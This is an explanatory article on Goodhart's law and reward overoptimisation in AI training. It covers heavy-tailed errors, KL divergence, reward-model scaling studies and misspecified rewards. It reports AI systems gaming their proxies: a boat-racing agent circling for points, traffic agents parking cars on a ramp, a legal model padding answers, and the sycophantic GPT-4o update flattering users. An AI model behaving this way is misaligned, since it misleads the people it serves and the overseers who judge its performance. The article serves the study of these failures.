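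For normally distributed errors, this growth is slow, roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of options. It is faster when large errors are more common. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the chance of an error exceeding t falls like e^(−t^θ), the largest of n errors grows like (log n)^(1/θ). With θ = ½, going from 1,000 options to a million roughly quadruples the winner's error. If the chance falls like 1/t³, the same increase in options makes the winner's error about ten times larger.

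When all options have the same true value, the curse makes the prediction wrong but does no harm, because any other choice would have been just as good. It becomes harmful when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose one fund is known to return exactly 0.5, while ten others return 0 but have estimates with unit normal errors. A buyer who picks the fund with the highest estimate will choose one of the worse funds 39 times out of 40.

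The investment researcher Richard Michaud made a similar criticism of portfolio software in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* (1989). The standard method estimates each asset's return, risk and correlation with other assets, then finds the mix with the best predicted balance of return and risk. It favours assets with high estimated returns, low estimated risk and low or negative estimated correlations. The estimates for these assets are also the most likely to be too favourable. Michaud therefore described such programs as maximisers of estimation error.

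The effect can be large. For example, two shares each earn 5 per cent a year more than cash, their returns have a standard deviation of 20 per cent, and the correlation between them is 0.99. An analyst knows the risks exactly but estimates the returns at 5.5 and 4.5 per cent. The mix with the highest predicted return per unit of risk puts 10.45 times the investor's wealth into the first share and bets 9.45 times that wealth against the second. Its predicted return is about 15 per cent, but its true return is 5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 34 per cent. An equal split would have earned the same return with a standard deviation of 20 per cent.

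The large positions turned two errors of half a percentage point into a single error of ten points. The damage depends on which positions the investor can take. An investor who can neither borrow nor bet against shares would put everything into the first share, which earns 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 per cent.

### When true value still rises

In the simple regressional case, with independent normal value and error, a formula gives the rate at which true value rises with the proxy. Suppose that both average 0, that their variances are σ²(V) and σ²(X), and that the proxy is their sum. The expected true value of an option with score u is then

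u × σ²(V) / (σ²(V) + σ²(X)).

Each gain in the proxy is therefore split between true value and error in proportion to their variances. If the error has four times the variance of true value, one fifth of each gain is true value. Picking the best of 10 options then gives an average score of 3.4 and an average true value of 0.7. With 1,000 options, the averages are 7.2 and 1.4, and with a million they are 10.9 and 2.2. Average true value keeps rising, but the gap between it and the average score more than triples, from 2.8 to 8.7.

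Gui and colleagues give a more general formula for errors that are normal and independent of true value. Expected true value then rises with the score at a rate equal to the variance of true value among options with that score, divided by the variance of the error. A variance can't be negative, so expected true value never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of true value.

The assumption of independence fails in the fertiliser example because the fitted line's error, 0.1x² − 0.1x + 0.017, and the true value both depend entirely on the amount of fertiliser, x. Between 5 and 20 units, the error rises by 36 while true value falls by 22.5. A high score in this range does not come from a mixture of real value and luck, because adding fertiliser both increases the error and reduces true value.

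### How the tail of the error decides the outcome

Independent errors can also cause a decline if very large ones are common enough. Suppose half of all options are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and an optimiser accepts only those that score above a threshold of 10. An option worth 1 then needs an error above 9, and an option worth 0 needs an error above 10. Standard normal errors don't cause a decline here, because an error above 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as one above 10, so almost every accepted option is worth 1.

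The table compares this with an exponential error, whose chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), and a power-law error, whose chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. Each entry is the share of accepted options that are worth 1:

| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 73% | 50% |

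With exponential errors, an option whose true value is higher by 1 needs 1 less from error to pass the threshold, which makes it about 2.7 times as likely to be accepted, however high the threshold is. With power-law errors, selection works well at first as the threshold rises. But an error above 999 is only 0.3 per cent more likely than one above 1,000, so at a threshold that high the optimiser does hardly better than a random choice.

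A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that, for a wide range of errors independent of true value, what happens to the average true value of accepted options as the threshold rises depends on how heavy the error's tail is. If the error meets a slightly stricter definition of heavy-tailed and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, this average returns to the average of all options. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

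The heaviness of the tail affects how much optimisation it takes before true value declines. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n selection with up to 512 options, using the Student t distribution, whose tails get lighter as its degrees of freedom increase. With 6 degrees of freedom or fewer, true value rose and then fell at every level of correlation they tried. With 30, it was still rising at 512 options, although under their theory it must eventually return to the average.

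### Weak and strong Goodhart regimes

The distinction between weak and strong regimes comes from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024). The regimes differ in how the measure correlates with the goal among the options that score highest on the measure. In the weak regime this correlation goes to zero, and in the strong regime it becomes negative.

In one of their cases, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a random choice is worth 0.5 on average. With exponential errors, stronger selection raises the average goal only up to a plateau, which is 0.90 if errors average 0.1 and 0.58 if they average 1. With power-law errors, the average goal rises, then falls sharply and returns to 0.5. The correlation between measure and goal turns negative because, once the threshold is high, an option with a low goal needs a larger error to pass it,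 and power-law errors that pass a higher bar tend to exceed it by more. The options with the very highest measures therefore tend to have slightly lower goals.

When both goal and error are normal, the variance-share formula implies that each further gain in the measure brings the same gain in the goal, on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a very weak form of Goodhart's law, since the correlation between measure and goal goes to zero extremely slowly. The correlation can be misleading here, as it falls only because selection leaves a narrow range of measures, over which the remaining noise hides the trend.

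Their approximate limits for safe selection depend heavily on the tail of the error distribution. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive when errors follow a power law. With normal errors, the correlation stays clearly positive down to about the top one in 50 billion. Someone who knows only that the overall correlation is 0.99 can't tell which limit applies.

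A heavy-tailed error need not cause trouble if the goal's own tail is heavier. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation among top options tends to 1. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Majka and El-Mhamdi call cases where optimisation remains useful *benign*, and they drop the assumption that goal and error are independent.

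### How a small KL divergence can buy unlimited proxy reward

Heavy tails also make KL divergence an unreliable measure of how far a policy has moved. Kwa and colleagues prove that if proxy scores are heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any target average score there is a policy that exceeds it with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

The method is to make very high scores slightly less rare. Pick a threshold t and raise the chance of scoring above it to 10/t, leaving the policy otherwise unchanged. This adds at least about 10 to the average score, because a score above t now occurs with probability 10/t. The cost in KL divergence is roughly that probability multiplied by the logarithm of how much it has increased. The table gives the cost in nats for three distributions of scores under the base policy:

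| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | Power-law scores | Exponential scores | Normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10 | 5,000,000 |

With power-law scores, the policy raises the chance that an answer passes the first threshold from one in a billion to one in a hundred. That is a ten-million-fold increase, but its logarithm is only about 16, and only 1 per cent of the policy's answers pass. At higher thresholds the logarithm grows slowly while the policy's chance of passing falls quickly, so the penalty for departing from the base policy, which is roughly the product of the two, shrinks towards zero. With normal scores, the base policy's chance of passing falls so fast that the logarithm grows much faster than the threshold.

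At the highest threshold, the policy behaves like the base policy 99.999 per cent of the time. If true value is light-tailed, such a small change can barely affect the average true value, so the proxy score can be enormous while true value is no higher than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the theorem shows only that the optimisation fails to raise true value, not that it causes a catastrophe.

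The result applies to language models because a reward model usually scores only the finished text. The proof adjusts the probability of each finished text, then works out the next-word probabilities that would produce those adjusted probabilities. It shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the proxy score and the divergence will keep growing under an ordinary KL penalty. They expect true value to end up near its starting level if the designer caps the divergence instead. A policy can make its rare high-scoring answers more extreme without increasing the divergence, whereas improving its ordinary answers uses some of the divergence the cap permits.

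The chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive to these rare changes. For the power-law policies in the table, it rises from about 100,000 at the first threshold to 100 million at the last, while the KL divergence falls. Zhang and colleagues prove that limits on the related Rényi divergence still restrict the proxy score for a family of heavy-tailed distributions.

Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the KL penalty can raise average true value without limit if true value and error are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit. They acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate independence. Their theorem for heavy-tailed errors, that a policy can reach high proxy reward with little KL divergence, does not need that assumption.

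### When optimisation does worse than a random choice

Adding an independent error to true value can make selection useless, but not worse on average than a random choice, however heavy the error's tail. An option with a higher true value needs a smaller error to pass any given threshold, so it is at least as likely to pass. The accepted options are therefore at least as good on average as the full set. In the fertiliser example, a random amount between 0 and 20 is worth −3.3 on average, but the optimiser gets −20, so independent error can't be the cause.

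Selection can do worse than chance only if the error depends on true value. Noisier scores for bad options are enough, even if every error is normally distributed with a mean of zero. Gui and colleagues show that as the number of options grows, the winner's true value approaches the level at which the error has the greatest variance. If that level is below average, best-of-n selection ends up worse than a random pick. In one simulation where selection failed, the proxy still ranked pairs of options correctly 83 per cent of the time.

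*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) applies the same idea to questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers are both normally distributed, but correct answers have a higher average and wrong answers vary more. The highest-scoring correct answer usually beats the highest-scoring wrong one when there are few samples, but falls behind after very roughly exp(d²/2s²) samples, where d is the difference between the average scores and s is the difference between the standard deviations.

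The crossing point is very sensitive to the spread of scores. If correct answers score 1 higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1, wrong answers catch up at about 3,000 samples when their standard deviation is 1.25, and at about 7 samples when it is 1.5. The formula is least reliable for such small numbers of samples, but the example shows that a modest difference in noise can matter more than a clear difference in average quality.

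Making a proxy more accurate for exceptional options can make it less useful. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is normally distributed with a variance of 1. If every option's score includes an independent normal error with a variance of 4, raising the selection threshold increases the average true value of the selected options without limit. If the error is removed for options worth more than 1 or less than −1, the proxy is more accurate overall, but almost all the very high scores come from options worth between −1 and 1, because only these still have errors that can raise their scores. The average true value then tends to 1 as the threshold rises, instead of growing without limit. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but options near the top of the noisy range need slightly smaller errors to reach a high score, so they dominate the selection.

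El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which stricter selection lowers the average value of the goal without limit. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but their tails are heavier where the goal is lower. Someone who checked only the average and variance of the errors would miss this difference between good options and terrible ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever the system has shown them. The measure underestimates this shift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score of any version was 56,539. The simulation illustrates the danger but is weak evidence about how common it is. Its formula for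 satisfaction can give up to 100,000 points for a single recommendation that almost exactly matches the user's taste, so a few such matches can decide the result.

### What measurements of reward models have found

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two openly available reward models had heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words or pieces of words) with each model, and used one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 sequences written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for the chatbot's text looked roughly normal, as did the other model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens included one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but the overall evidence was consistent with a light one.

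They also searched directly for text that Starling would score highly. The best text they found was so unlikely under the chatbot that using it 1 per cent of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search therefore did not find the high reward at low KL divergence that their theorem describes. However, it covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and the tests measured the tails of the scores, not of the errors.

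If reward models have light-tailed errors that are independent of true value, strong optimisation should keep raising true value. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and true value are not independent, and that text which exploits the reward model's errors also tends to be bad. They acknowledge other possibilities, such as heavier-tailed errors in the reward models that Gao and colleagues used.

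More recent work supports the idea that errors depend on true value. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, which is the pattern that leads to failure with many samples.

Gui and colleagues compared scores with correctness for 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the four highest-scoring answers were correct at least as often as the average answer. The other six all involved a set of Python programming problems. For three of these, accuracy fell with every increase in the number of samples. For example, the program that a Starling 7B model scored highest out of 32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a randomly chosen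 one. Independent errors can't produce a result worse than chance, so these reward models' errors must depend on whether the program is correct.

In these three cases the reward models were misleading from the first comparison, so the cases are not good examples of extremal failure. Only one combination clearly improved at first and then declined. Eurus-RM-7B was most accurate when choosing between 2 programs, and was 5.9 points less accurate when choosing among 32.

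Gui and colleagues tried to use the spread of the highest scores to predict which combinations would benefit from fewer samples, but did no better than chance. This makes Kwa and colleagues' tests less reassuring, since a reward model can have normal-looking scores and still give the highest ones to wrong answers.

A separate experiment suggests that unfamiliar input can change how many answers a reward model can choose among before accuracy falls. Gui and colleagues used the reward model Tulu-3 8B to choose among up to 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems. Accuracy did not reliably decline when the model was given both question and answer. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked with 4 answers to choose from and was 6 points lower with 256. Hiding the question but keeping the usual conversation layout produced no reliable decline, so the unfamiliar layout may have been partly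 responsible.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* builds on El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results to argue that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Human goals are complex, so the error can grow in many directions and is unlikely to have a thinner tail than the goal in all of them. The paper offers no supporting measurements, and most of the combinations that Gui and colleagues tested showed no such failure. But those tests used tasks with checkable answers and at most 32 samples, which is far less optimisation than the argument concerns.

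The paper also argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because developers have no formula for the true goal and so can't know the tail of the error. This claim is too strong for tasks where people or answer keys can judge individual results, since Gui and colleagues measured the relation without such a formula. It is more convincing for optimisation that goes beyond the tests. Suppose one answer in a million gets an enormous, undeserved score. A test on 10,000 answers would miss the fault about 99 times in 100, but a search through 10 million would find about ten such answers and pick one of them.

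## What happens when an AI system is trained on a wrong or learned reward?

Training an AI system is a search, much like picking the best of many answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts, a reward function scores its actions, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. After many rounds, the system may behave in ways nobody had seen when the reward function was written or learned.

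Extremal failure in such training has three signs: the proxy rises, an independent measure of true value falls, and the system's behaviour lies outside the observed region. Researchers usually measure the first two but only infer the third. If the behaviour is within the observed region, true value may have fallen because the proxy was misleading from the start or because the system tampered with its own score.

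### Rewards written by hand

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress towards the finish, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent instead found a lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but its average score was 20 per cent higher than human players' scores.

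This looks like extremal failure, because circling in a lagoon is far outside the kind of play the researchers had in mind, in which people try to win the race and collect targets on the way. That kind of play serves as the observed region here, since a hand-written reward has no training data. But OpenAI described only the agent's final behaviour, so we can't tell whether it raced better at first, before the score stopped reflecting progress.

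In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied such failures more systematically in four simulated environments. The agent controls some of the cars on a highway, sets Covid restrictions for a city, gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, or flies a plane in the Atari game *Riverraid*. They wrote nine flawed proxies, trained agents on each, and measured the true reward separately.

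The proxies contain three types of error. In *misweighting*, the proxy covers the right concerns but gives one of them the wrong weight. In an *ontological* error, it uses a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time. In a *scope* error, it measures only part of the relevant area or period.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Type of error | Did true reward fall in larger agents? |
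|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Covid | Gives health too little weight | Misweighting | No |
| Covid | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
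| *Riverraid* | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No |
| *Riverraid* | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No |
| Insulin | Scores health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes, but not suddenly |

Pan and colleagues made agents more capable mainly by giving them more parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The largest agent had 100 to 10,000 times as many as the smallest, depending on the environment. In the four sudden cases, true reward dropped sharply at a certain size and the agents began to behave in a qualitatively different way. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*. A developer who had tested only smaller agents would have had little warning.

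The clearest example comes from a highway with an on-ramp. Smaller agents merged their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other drivers a little. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp, which can earn a higher reward when the reward is average speed. Suppose that ten cars on the highway travel at 20 metres per second, and that if an eleventh merges, all eleven travel at 18. Parking the eleventh car on the ramp means its passengers never arrive, but it raises the average from 18 to 200/11, or about 18.2.

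This case fits the extremal pattern well. As long as every car keeps moving, a higher average speed means shorter commutes, and the relation fails only when a car stops permanently. The Covid case is closer to the problem of missing attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Larger agents imposed restrictions before there were visible signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low but did not account for the public anger it might cause.

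The insulin case is mostly a disagreement about the goal. Larger agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues took the patient's costs as the true reward. At the prices they assumed, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, a treatment costs the patient more than it saves if it uses more than about 4,200 extra units to prevent one visit. A patient who could afford the insulin might still prefer that treatment.

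The phase transitions are jumps between separately trained agents of different sizes, so they don't show that true reward collapses suddenly while a single agent is training. More training can still lower true reward. In *Riverraid*, with the proxy that undervalued smooth movement, true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued, even though larger agents did no worse. When Pan and colleagues gave traffic agents finer control over acceleration, true reward fell while the proxy stayed about the same, so a more capable agent can do worse on the true reward without scoring noticeably higher on the proxy.

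They also tested whether measuring the correlation between the proxy and the true reward would have exposed the bad proxies. Over 30 runs of each agent, the correlation was positive in most cases, including some where larger agents did worse. Training lowered the correlation, but it usually stayed high.

Detectors that measured how far an agent's behaviour had moved from that of a trusted smaller agent were only partly successful at identifying bad agents. Each of the three reported detectors failed on at least one of five tasks, ranking a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one less than 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would achieve 50 per cent.

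### A reward model in place of human judges

Nobody can write a formula for how good an answer to any question is, so chatbot developers learn the reward from people's comparisons of answers. Studying overoptimisation then requires many more human judgements of the optimised answers. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced these human judges with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters (6B). They called it the *gold* reward model and treated its scores as the true value.

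The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing.

They then optimised against each proxy using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged and selects whichever of its n answers scores highest on the proxy. The KL divergence of the selected answers from the base policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000. Reinforcement learning changes the policy a little at each step. Its divergence has no simple formula, but it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

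In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the base policy's average gold score to 0. The formulas that fitted best were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here R is the average gold score. It rises faster when α is larger and starts to fall earlier when β is larger. Both coefficients depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues note that the second formula is probably wrong very close to the base policy, where its slope is infinite.

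The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the score peaks.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β times that distance. The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

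The table uses invented values to show the shapes, with α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.25 for reinforcement learning:

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 1.01 |
| 64 | 8 | out of reach | 0.64 |

Best-of-n peaks here with about 150 answers, but would need 24 million to lose its whole gain. Reinforcement learning peaks at about 16 nats. In the real results, too, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve and to overoptimise. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimise.

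Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

### What changed the peak

Larger reward models gave higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size, so the improvement came almost entirely from a smaller β. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons made a substantial difference, but repeating the same comparisons four times had no effect.

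Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A 6B policy started with better answers than a 1.2B policy and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their peak at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The comparison covered only these two sizes.

Developers often reduce the reward by a *KL penalty* that grows as the policy moves away from the base policy. In this experiment the penalty acted like early stopping. A penalised policy settled closer to the base policy, but its gold score was about the same as that of an unpenalised policy at that distance. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance, so it widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

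### Why Gao and colleagues blame extremal Goodhart

The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d. Independent, normally distributed noise would have slowed the rise in the gold score but could not have reversed it. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret the gap between the proxy's slope and α as regressional Goodhart, and attribute the fall in the gold score to something else.

They attribute the fall, and most of β, to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation moves the policy's answers away from the reward model's training data. They see the smaller β of larger reward models as a sign that these models are more robust to unfamiliar answers.

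This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Errors that depend on true value within the familiar range could also produce a fall, and Gao and colleagues did not measure how unfamiliar the optimised answers were. Best-of-n sampling also leaves the base policy unchanged. The highest-scoring of 60,000 answers may be unlike anything in the training comparisons, but that would be because it is rare, not because the policy has learned a new kind of behaviour.

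One of their examples shows how noisy the pattern is for a single question. A proxy with 12 million parameters chooses among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, it picks "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With 100 or 1,000, it picks a description of a tornado, which has a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picks a definition of a pothole, which has a gold score of 0.55. The fall in the gold score is thus a tendency across many questions. The gold model also scores the pothole above the correct answer, a sponge, so it is an imperfect substitute for human judgement.

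### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, trains a policy on comparisons between pairs of answers without first fitting a reward model. It makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the base policy. The policy's probabilities then serve as an implicit reward.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it consistently in DPO and two related methods, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the same humped curves as common for such methods. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) applied the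 curve from Gao and colleagues to summaries of Reddit posts, again with a gold reward model as the judge.

DPO may lead a model to unfamiliar answers because it only requires the preferred answer to become more likely relative to the rejected one. Suppose the base policy gives each answer a probability of 10 per cent, and training lowers the preferred answer to 5 per cent and the rejected one to 0.5 per cent. This counts as an improvement under DPO, but the remaining 14.5 percentage points have gone to other answers, including some that nobody has compared.

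### How much can more comparisons buy?

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one using a newer gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they measured the highest gold score best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. This peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

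Their theory explains why the growth is so slow. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers. If the answers have independent, normally distributed true values, the best of 2M is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations better than average, and no training method can gain more than that from the comparisons. Doubling the limit for 1,000 comparisons would take about 8 trillion comparisons. Real reward models can learn about one answer from another, which the assumption of independence largely rules out.

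Aouad and colleagues conclude that how far a developer lets a policy move, measured in KL divergence, should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. If it grows faster, the policy risks overoptimisation. Their theory explains why true value stops rising, but not why it would fall. The ideal proxy in their proof scores each answer at its expected true value given the comparisons, and maximising that proxy can't lower true value on average. A fall requires a reward model that estimates true value less accurately from the data than the ideal proxy does.

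The experiments support slow growth more strongly than they support the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of the logarithm, and slightly better when the comparisons were noisy. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies against the proxies, so their results cover only selection among a base policy's answers.

### AI judges that get fooled

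A developer can replace a reward model that outputs a number with a language model that reads two answers and writes which is better. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested such judges on creative writing. They trained their gold judge, a 32B model, on 21,000 pairs of human-written Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes in each pair as better. On new pairs, it agreed with the votes 79 per cent of the time. They then used its labels on stories to train smaller judges, and used those judges to train policies with a version of DPO that keeps generating new pairs of stories.

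Some of the smaller judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned in writing first. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold rating, and in five of the eight there was reasonably clear statistical evidence of a difference. The two groups of judges were also trained differently, so the reasoning may not explain the difference.

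Several policies overoptimised. In one experiment, a 4B policy trained by a 4B reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and finished at 501. These are Elo ratings, and on the usual scale a 302-point gap means the gold judge would prefer a story from the policy at its peak to one from the final policy about 85 per cent of the time. Across the eight comparisons, policies lost an average of 130 points after their peak when trained by reasoning judges and 60 when trained by verdict-only judges.

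Some of these results seem to contradict Gao and colleagues, who found that policy size hardly affected the peak. With a reasoning judge, an 8B policy peaked after about 130 training steps and a 4B policy after about 320, while smaller policies were still near their best when training ended after about 460. However, Gao and colleagues measured distance in KL divergence, not steps, and the results may differ because larger policies move further with each step.

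Results for the setting that holds a policy near its starting point also seem to conflict with the early-stopping result. The peak gold rating was 1,122 with the weakest setting and only 357 with the strongest. Both results could hold if the strongest setting halted the policy while it was still improving. The recorded KL divergence at those peaks was about 0.9 nats for the weakest setting and 0.06 for the strongest, but Raychev and colleagues caution that the KL figures had been smoothed and don't establish a safe distance.

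A judge's accuracy also poorly predicted how well it would train a policy. One partly trained 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 79.2 per cent of pairs, yet it trained a better policy than a later version that agreed on 82.3 per cent. Gao and colleagues had earlier found weak evidence that reward models with equal test performance would withstand optimisation equally well.

The proxy rises and the gold rating falls in several of these runs, and the policies' stories differ from the human-written ones the judges learned from. But the gold judge also learned only from human-written stories, so it may be wrong about the policies' stories too. In one setting, a policy trained on a verdict-only judge began 94 per cent of its stories with the same line at its peak, yet the gold judge rated it highly. A different AI judge compared 80 pairs of peak stories and preferred those from the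 verdict-only judges' policies in only 42. The results are consistent with extremal failure, but without human readers they can't show when the stories got worse.

### Failures that KL divergence does not explain

If unfamiliar answers cause the fall, policies that have moved further from the base policy should be at greater risk. KL divergence, a measure of how far a policy has moved, tracks this risk only roughly. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained policies with a reward for varied answers in place of the usual penalty for leaving the base policy. Models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters moved steadily away from the base policy without immediate collapse, but a model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimised severely at similar distances.

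*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model that became less accurate early in training. It was trained with GRPO, which generates a group of answers to each question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007 nats.

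That last figure can't be taken at face value. A policy that has moved k nats can change the probability of any kind of answer by at most √(k/2). The logged values therefore allow accuracy to differ by at most about 8 percentage points between steps 15 and 45, apart from sampling error, but it fell by 17. The logged values may be averages per token, in which case the policy would have moved about 2 nats over a 300-token answer. Or the test may have used each model's single most likely answer, which can change abruptly after a small shift in probabilities. With only 84 questions, chance may also have contributed.

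By the end of training, the answers to 141 of 320 test questions had changed from right to wrong, and only 4 had changed from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon, which resembles the familiar pattern of a policy pursuing superficial signs of quality. A proxy that was misleading from the start explains these results better than one that failed only at the extremes, because the proxy and true reward had a correlation near zero during training and accuracy was already falling at the earliest checkpoints.

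### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning excessively agreeable. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of the cause. OpenAI trains its chatbots on a combination of reward signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes involving memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

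Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations showed no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The company decided to trust the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

This evidence can't show whether the failure was extremal. OpenAI did not publish how reward and sycophancy changed during training, so nobody outside the company can check whether the model improved before it got worse. The test users' reaction also points to a different explanation. If people did approve of the flattering answers, a model was right to predict their approval, and the mistake was to treat approval as a measure of what was good for them. Gao and colleagues warned that their experiment leaves out this source of failure, because it treats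 the gold model's labels as the truth. OpenAI's account also fits Pan and colleagues' misweighting, since it describes a change in the balance between several signals.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the time horizon

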